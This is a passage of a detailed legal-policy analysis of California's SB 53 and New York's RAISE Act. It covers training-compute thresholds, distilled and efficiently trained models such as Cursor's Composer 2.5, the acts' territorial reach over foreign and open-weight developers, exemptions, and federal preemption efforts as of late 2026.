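Neither model reaches the threshold on either reading. Composer 2.5 would pass it only if the base model's true compute were at least two and a half times the estimate. Cursor's percentages may also leave out the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. If Cursor trained once on every token it generated, including that compute would raise Composer 2.5's total only to about 5 × 10^25 operations. But Cursor put more than five times as much compute into Composer 2.5 as the base model had needed. A company that did the same with a base of 3 × 10^25 operations would be well above the threshold, even on the narrow reading.

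Cursor could also have argued that a coding model isn't a foundation model, because the law covers only models "designed for generality of output". Its technical report describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. That argument would be risky, because the report also describes people using the model to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs, and a model retrained from a general one keeps much of its general ability. The argument wasn't available under the original RAISE Act, which covered any AI model above its compute and cost thresholds, however narrow.

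Outsiders may not know that a model is built on another developer's model. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi, and users worked it out. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Neither state requires transparency reports to name the base model, so a developer could leave out the same information about a covered model.

Moonshot did not object to the use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Such an arrangement shouldn't make the companies a group acting in concert under New York's law, at least if the licence gives neither a say in the other's training. They might be such a group if they jointly designed the base model for one customer's product.

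In May 2026 Cursor said it was training a "significantly larger" model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* gave a range of ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 is 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the threshold. Even ten times the smaller figure for Composer 2 is 2.4 × 10^26.

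That model was probably Grok 4.5. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes it as the first model the two companies built together, and they released it in July. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). If Cursor's part in the work amounted to training the model, it may have been a frontier developer for some months before it joined the group. Its tier in that period would depend on its own revenue in 2025. The Indian Express reported annualised revenue above $2 billion in May 2026, but that doesn't show what Cursor earned in 2025.

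The purchase makes the tier easy to determine, because the Cursor product now belongs to a group with revenue far above $500 million. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product has been called Grok Build since 30 November. It is still unclear whether Cursor's old company needs its own disclosure statement in New York for a model it helped to train.

### Distillation and the clause New York deleted

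In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost, because the teacher's answers are better training material than ordinary text.

Suppose a company trains a student model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations and generating the teacher's text takes 8 × 10^23, so the total is less than 7 percent of the threshold. Training the teacher might have taken 5 × 10^26 operations, but that compute was for the teacher's "original training run", so on a natural reading neither law counts it towards the student.

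The RAISE Act once had a rule for distilled models. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Developers had to price the compute for the final training run at average published cloud rates in the United States. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100, $5 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5 percent of today's threshold.

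This rule did not extend the bill's safety duties to small start-ups, because only a "large developer" owed them, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, overlooks that definition. Its example is a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for disasters, but a company with $30 million could not have spent enough to be a large developer.

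A company that only distilled other companies' models would therefore have needed an unusually large programme to be covered, such as 21 models at $5 million each. The clause mattered much more for the leading labs, because they were already large developers and many of them sell smaller, cheaper versions of their best models. Under the June 2025 text, they needed a safety protocol before releasing a distilled version costing more than $5 million, and had to report safety incidents involving it within 72 hours. They also could not release it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

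Under the current laws, a distilled version below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, even if a frontier developer made it from one, so it needs no transparency report. Under SB 53, a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving such models. New York's legislature also removed the RAISE Act's requirement that developers test whether a frontier model could help create another one in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer's framework under the current act doesn't have to cover that specifically.

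Whether a small model counts as a frontier model now depends on how the lab makes it. If the lab removes parameters from a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and retrains what is left, the original run counts and the small model is a frontier model. The original run doesn't count if the lab trains a new model on the large one's answers, even though the two small models could be equally capable and dangerous.

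But the old clause would not have been easy to apply. It covered only "supervised learning" in which a larger model trained a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its smaller model was noticeably weaker than the larger one, or that it had used reinforcement learning. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 shows another difficulty. When the model made a mistake during training, Cursor gave a copy of it a hint, then trained the original, without the hint, to behave more like the copy. Cursor calls this distillation, but the model and its copy are the same size.

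Lawmakers have not publicly explained why they dropped this clause. Governor Hochul complained more broadly that the bill lacked specificity, and she wanted the two states to have "a unified benchmark", as quoted in the National Law Review. SB 53 had no distillation clause, and the amendment replaced New York's whole article with text modelled on California's, so lawmakers most likely dropped the clause along with everything else that wasn't in California's law. The National Law Review article predates the final text and describes distilled models as covered, which is no longer correct.

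### Getting more from less compute

A company can also stay below the threshold by training more efficiently. The largest single saving comes from using only some of a model's parameters for each token, as Kimi K2 does. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A model that used all 1.04 trillion parameters for every token would have needed 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold. That model would probably have been better, but not in proportion to the additional compute.

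Developers can also avoid wasting operations in the final run by choosing data carefully and running small experiments first. Before its large run, Cursor tested its training recipe on a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of extra training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

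These savings can let a developer match the leading models in one field. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 equalled Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two coding benchmarks and cost less than a dollar a task, compared with as much as eleven dollars for the other models. One of the benchmarks is Cursor's own, and neither covers biology or other general knowledge. But coding skills are close to those needed for cyberattacks, one of the dangers that both laws address.

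The best-known measurement of the general trend is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). It compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests and estimated how much compute each needed for a given score. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations in February 2025.

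| Time for the requirement to halve | Compute needed for the same performance in January 2027 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 3.2 × 10^25 |

At any of these rates, a company could match the performance of an early frontier model while staying well below the threshold. The figures are only a guide, because they are based on text prediction rather than dangerous abilities, and the data end before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

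Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific doubt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested individual innovations on small models and added estimates from other research, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, far below the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the earlier work implied. Much of the difference came from improvements that save more compute as models get larger. If they are right, efficiency gains have helped companies near the frontier more than those training small models, and a start-up with a modest budget shouldn't assume that the compute it needs will halve every eight months.

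### Whether compute still tracks risk

Training compute is no longer a reliable way to rank even one company's models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI's newer model used less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI could have scaled up the later stages of training further, but Epoch AI thinks it chose not to take the time because of competition. Epoch AI regarded the drop as temporary because it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

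The same analysis shows how a company can shift compute to uses that the laws don't count. Epoch AI considered only the final training run. It thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The laws appear to leave out most such experiments. They also leave out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, although a model can often do better by working on a problem for longer or making several attempts.

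In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will not identify the dangerous models for long. Evidence from Cursor and Mistral supports this point, since both produced models with strong technical skills using well under half the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main defence of using compute to set thresholds. They argue that compute is measurable, that a developer can estimate it before training, and that because compute is expensive, a high threshold excludes most small companies. They recommend using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer attention, and other tests to decide what the developer must do. They don't claim that compute measures danger. California's working group took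 a similar view.

The defence is strongest for new abilities. The largest developers can apply the same efficiency gains to far more chips, so a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a model above 10^26 operations, where the developer has to report on it, and only later in smaller ones. That gives governments some warning. If the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a model that first needs 4 × 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^26 after 16 months.

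SB 53 and RAISE use only part of this approach. They attach duties to the first filter itself, and neither has a second test that could bring in a smaller model once someone shows it is dangerous. The threshold still identifies the most advanced developers reasonably well, but it was never an adequate way to find every model that could cause a catastrophe, and it gets worse at this with each gain in efficiency.

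Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover Composer 2.5 and probably Mistral Large 4, but about thirty models had passed that level by the summer of 2025, including many that nobody now considers dangerous. A rule for distilled models would be narrower, since it could cover small versions of frontier models without covering every company that trains at the same scale.

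### Is anyone staying below the line because of the laws?

There is no public evidence that a company has limited a training run to avoid SB 53 or RAISE, and none appears to have said so. Compute estimates for uncovered companies give no sign of it either. The highest for a recent model is about 4 × 10^25, for Composer 2.5, and a company avoiding the laws would not need to stop so far below the threshold.

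These companies had other reasons to train smaller models. Cohere wanted customers to be able to run Command A on two chips, and Mistral was waiting for hardware. Cursor says it chose Kimi after testing candidates on their coding knowledge, their ability to predict Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run, and mentions no legal consideration. Within months of SB 53 taking effect, it had also begun a training run that would probably take it over the threshold.

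Developers have little incentive to stay below 10^26 operations. A smaller frontier developer has little paperwork and faces no civil penalty under either law. A company with high revenue would have heavier duties, but a framework and a few safety staff cost little compared with the value of a better model. Staying below the threshold makes most sense for a company with high revenue and only a passing interest in AI, such as the supermarket chain in the earlier example. It could modify an existing model for much less than the cost of a training run above the threshold, and would probably do so even if there were no law.

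It would be hard to detect from outside whether a developer was deliberately staying below the legal limit. The clearest sign would be a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations, but even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three. They couldn't reliably distinguish a model at 9.5 × 10^25 from one at 1.5 × 10^26. Better evidence, such as a training plan that includes the legal limit, would have to come from inside a company.

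## Location, exemptions and federal law

A company that exceeds the compute threshold can still fall outside one or both laws because of where it builds and offers its model or what kind of organisation it is. Congress or a federal court could also remove some of the duties for all developers.

### How far each law reaches

Section 1425 of RAISE, in the New York State Senate text, limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The developer's own location doesn't matter, so a Texas developer with no New York office has duties under the act once it offers a frontier model to New Yorkers, and a Manhattan developer has none for a model it builds and uses entirely outside the state. The clause sets no minimum level of activity, so the act probably covers a model if even a few engineers in a New York office help train it.

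SB 53 has no clause limiting it to conduct in California, and Morrison Foerster concluded that it may therefore apply to conduct outside the state. California courts presume that a statute governs only events inside the state unless its text or purpose clearly shows otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to residents of other states for the days they worked in California, but refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to their work elsewhere.

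On that approach, SB 53 covers a laboratory that trains its models in California, wherever its customers are. It probably also covers a laboratory outside the state for models it offers to Californians, but not one that operates entirely in Europe. The state could reply that the enacted text, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), tells courts to interpret the act liberally, but that instruction is general, and courts usually want a clearer sign before applying a statute abroad.

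The federal Constitution bars a state from favouring local businesses over outside ones and from burdening interstate trade in a way that clearly outweighs the local benefits. Lawyers call the second rule the *Pike* test. In April 2026 xAI used it to challenge a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI also argued that the law regulated conduct in other states, because it applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled.

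The argument that SB 53 regulates conduct in other states has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside California. But that ban applied only to meat sold in California, so a developer with no customers there would have a better case against SB 53 than the farmers had. The *Pike* test looks less promising for developers, because publishing and filing documents costs them little.

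Even if a law applies, the state needs a court with power over the company. A company based in the state can be sued there over anything. To sue a company based elsewhere, the state generally has to show that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the case relates to that business.

### A French company with a New York customer

No French company is known to have passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and Mistral's largest model used perhaps a fifth of that. Suppose Mistral's next model passes the threshold and a New York law firm buys access through an API, which lets the firm's software send requests to the model in France.

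Mistral probably couldn't avoid the RAISE Act by arguing that its model operates in France and only the answers reach New York. It would still be making the model available to a customer in New York, and a single customer is enough. Selling through an American cloud company wouldn't help either, since section 1425 does not specify who must deploy or operate the model.

Once RAISE applies to a model, its duties also cover events outside New York. Mistral would have to report a critical safety incident in Lyon to DIGIT within 72 hours. If its revenue put it in the upper tier, it would also need a current disclosure statement before the sale. The act would not cover its other frontier models as long as they had no connection with New York.

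The sale would not trigger SB 53, which would probably apply only once Mistral had Californian customers or staff working on the model there.

New York could sue over a model that Mistral sold to a New York firm, but collecting a penalty might be harder. Courts generally don't enforce another country's fines, so the state would depend on Mistral's American assets and its wish to keep American customers. That wish would probably be enough to make Mistral comply, especially since the EU's AI Act already requires similar safety documents from developers of the largest models.

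### Blocking New York users

A developer in Seattle could try to stay outside RAISE by blocking users with New York internet or billing addresses. If it also kept its staff and servers out of the state, it would have a good argument that the act does not apply.

Some New Yorkers would get around a block by using software that hides their location. RAISE has no exception for developers that take reasonable precautions, but it would be odd to say that a company had made a model available to people it was trying to exclude. Business customers are a bigger problem. If a Boston software company builds the model into a product and sells that product to hospitals in Albany, people in New York are using the model with the developer's permission. The developer would have to forbid such sales by contract and check that customers complied. It would also have to stop employees from using the model from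 home in Brooklyn, since that could count as operating it partly in New York.

A developer would gain very little by blocking New Yorkers. A smaller frontier developer has few obligations to avoid, and a large one would lose New York's banks, hospitals and media companies as customers while still having to produce most of the same documents for California. Blocking Californians as well might take a Seattle developer outside SB 53, but it would not exempt one that trains its models in San Francisco.

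### Chinese developers and open weights

No credible public estimate appears to put a Chinese developer's model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the published figures for open-weight models imply totals well below it. DeepSeek said it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Even a model with 104 billion active parameters, the highest figure in the Tom's Hardware comparison, would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

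Closed models are harder to judge. Alibaba said in 2025 that Qwen3-Max had more than 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not say how many parameters were active. The model would have needed about 460 billion active parameters to reach the threshold through pre-training, which is unlikely but possible.

Chip supplies don't settle whether Chinese developers can reach 10^26 operations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200. If Alibaba's allocation consisted of H200s, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days at 35 percent utilisation. Chinese developers have also rented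 restricted chips in overseas data centres, which the department tried to stop with an interim rule on 16 November, so counting only the chips inside China understates what these companies can use.

Suppose Alibaba trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a hospital in Buffalo downloads and runs them. RAISE would apply because "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, and the model would be operating in New York. Alibaba's revenue would put it in the upper tier, so it would need a framework and a disclosure statement. The hospital would have no obligations because it didn't train the model.

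New York would then have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over Alibaba. Posting a file that anyone can download usually doesn't expose a company to lawsuits in every state, so the attorney general would look for stronger connections, such as paying customers in New York. Many Chinese developers publish weights through Hugging Face, a company founded in New York City, and an agreement with a New York host might help. Alibaba also sells cloud services in the United States, and ignoring a judgment could put that business at risk. A small Chinese laboratory with no American customers or assets could probably ignore one, because a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American state's penalty.

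California would face the same obstacles and would also have to persuade a court that SB 53 applies to a model trained in China. Neither statute lets the state force a hosting company to remove the weights, and other copies would remain in circulation even if the company removed them.

A Chinese company could also argue that the case intrudes on the federal government's control of foreign policy. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in August 2026 when she struck down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which would have charged energy companies for past emissions. She held that federal control of foreign affairs was a separate reason the state could not recover costs from foreign producers (Dechert, *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted*, 2026). RAISE is easier to defend because it requires a model to have some connection with New York, and no federal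 statute yet governs frontier models. The climate law charged companies for emissions around the world, in a field that Congress had put under federal control. The company's argument would be stronger if New York singled out Chinese developers for enforcement.

### Universities and public computing

RAISE exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state", but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Columbia could train a frontier model for research without having to comply with the act, but the exemption would probably not cover licensing that model to a bank. A company that trained the model jointly with Columbia would have no exemption of its own, and neither would a university in another state, even if people used its model in New York.

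The act also exempts the Empire AI consortium and its related institute. The consortium is a group of New York research institutions that share a state-backed supercomputer. The exemption isn't limited to research, but it covers only the consortium and the institute, so a start-up using the same computers would still have to count its computing operations.

Morrison Foerster and Mondaq both point out that SB 53 has no equivalent exemption for universities. A private university could therefore become a large frontier developer, with the same duties as xAI. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so it would qualify if one of its research groups did a training run above 10^26 operations and if tuition, grants and hospital income count as gross revenue.

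SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would sit within the University of California if possible. The CalCompute provisions depend on funding, and the act does not exempt models trained on the cluster. The University of California might still be exempt as a public body, in which case Stanford, a private university, would have duties that Berkeley did not.

This matters little in either state for now, because few academic groups can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. It could matter within a few years if hardware prices keep falling.

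### Government bodies and their contractors

New York's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that government bodies are not persons and so can't be frontier developers. A federal laboratory or a state agency could therefore train a frontier model without registering. SB 53 doesn't define "person", but California courts usually assume that general terms do not include public bodies where including them would interfere with their public functions. The Constitution also prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations without its consent.

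Private contractors remain covered, because a company that trains a frontier model for the Defense Department is still the one training it. A federal contract overrides SB 53 only where the act "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. A contract that required a company to keep a model's existence secret would probably excuse it from publishing a transparency report on that model, but not from protecting whistleblowers unless the contract also conflicted with those protections. RAISE has no such clause, so a contractor would rely on the act's permission to redact documents for national security, or on the general rule that federal law prevails over state law.

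Both acts also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer's framework therefore doesn't have to address a lawful U.S. military cyberattack that uses its model, but it must still address the risk that criminals will use the same capabilities.

It is less certain whether state-owned companies are covered. New York's definition lists "company," which could include one owned by a foreign government, but the word "other" before "nongovernmental" suggests that everything on the list must be nongovernmental. Such a company might also claim immunity in an American court, although federal law generally denies immunity for commercial activities.

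### Models used only inside a company

Neither law exempts a model because its developer keeps it private, but where the model is developed and used can affect whether the laws apply. A Texas company that trained and used a model only in Texas would be outside RAISE and probably outside SB 53. If it opened a New York office and let the staff there use the model, RAISE would then apply. The company might not notice the change, since it would have released nothing and might not think of an internal tool as operating in another state.

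It is also uncertain whether sharing a model within a corporate group counts as deployment. Deployment requires a "third party", which neither act defines. If xAI gave an unreleased model to SpaceX, a separate legal entity, that could be deployment on a literal reading. It is more natural to treat a parent and its subsidiary as insiders, because the transparency report is meant to inform people outside the business. Giving the model to an affiliate that runs an unrelated business would be harder to describe as internal use, and letting that affiliate's customers use it would clearly be deployment.

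### Following a federal standard instead

Both states let a developer comply with their incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard. The state office must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer must then declare that it will follow the document. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

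A federal standard with a ten-day reporting deadline could qualify in California, where developers have 15 days, but probably not in New York, where they have 72 hours. New York also requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it.

A company that chooses this option and misses the federal deadline violates state law. Federal guidance can qualify, so an otherwise voluntary document could become binding on companies that opt in. Opting in doesn't change whether a company is covered or any of its other duties. Neither state appears to have designated a standard yet.

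### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up the task force in January. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes an internal memo that listed possible grounds for lawsuits, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations.

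The order does not suspend either law, and a president cannot repeal a state statute. The broadband money gives a state a reason to amend its law, but the law applies to the same companies until the state does.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement, in which it argued that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if finalized, the statement would directly affect SB 53 or RAISE only if a court accepted its reasoning. That reasoning would apply poorly to either law, since neither requires developers to change a model's answers to avoid discrimination.

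There appears to be no lawsuit seeking to strike down either law. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado was compelling companies to discriminate by race and sex, which has no obvious use against laws about catastrophic risk. The commerce and free speech arguments could be adapted, and xAI's appeal over California's training-data law may show how well the free speech argument works.

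A developer could also raise constitutional objections as a defence. On 15 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If the state relies on SB 53 in that case, OpenAI could ask the court to rule on the act's validity.

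Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have generally had to limit orders blocking enforcement to what the parties in the case need. A developer such as xAI could therefore win relief from a duty that still applied to its competitors.

Congress can override both laws, but its attempts so far have failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and supporters later failed to put one in the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands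 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's binding safety duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft might therefore have freed a well-funded laboratory with no sales from its state duties without imposing any federal ones.

The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would impose federal duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee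 this Summer* (2026), even though the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

In November Trahan proposed a different rule, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter requirements. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but New York's could stay. Other requirements would be harder to compare. A court might have to decide whether a state law that requires a more detailed framework but no audit is stricter than a federal law that requires a simpler framework and an audit.

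| Federal action | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | None |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposed | None unless a court adopts its reasoning |
| Suit to strike down SB 53 or RAISE | None known | A win could free the company that sued, or everyone if a higher court struck down the law |
| June draft's three-year freeze | Not enacted | State duties tied to development could lapse for both tiers |
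| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Pending in the House | Federal duties would probably replace most state ones |
| Trahan's revision | Proposed | Companies would owe the federal duties and any stricter state ones |

Even the bill as introduced might leave parts of the state laws in place. California's whistleblower protections are not clearly about transparency, audits or incident reporting, so a company might still need to know whether it is a frontier developer under SB 53. Whether New York's registration rules would survive could also be disputed.

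H.R. 9925 will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. With at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, Democrats could not override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Trump has asked for a law that displaces state rules, so he may not sign one that preserves the strictest of them.
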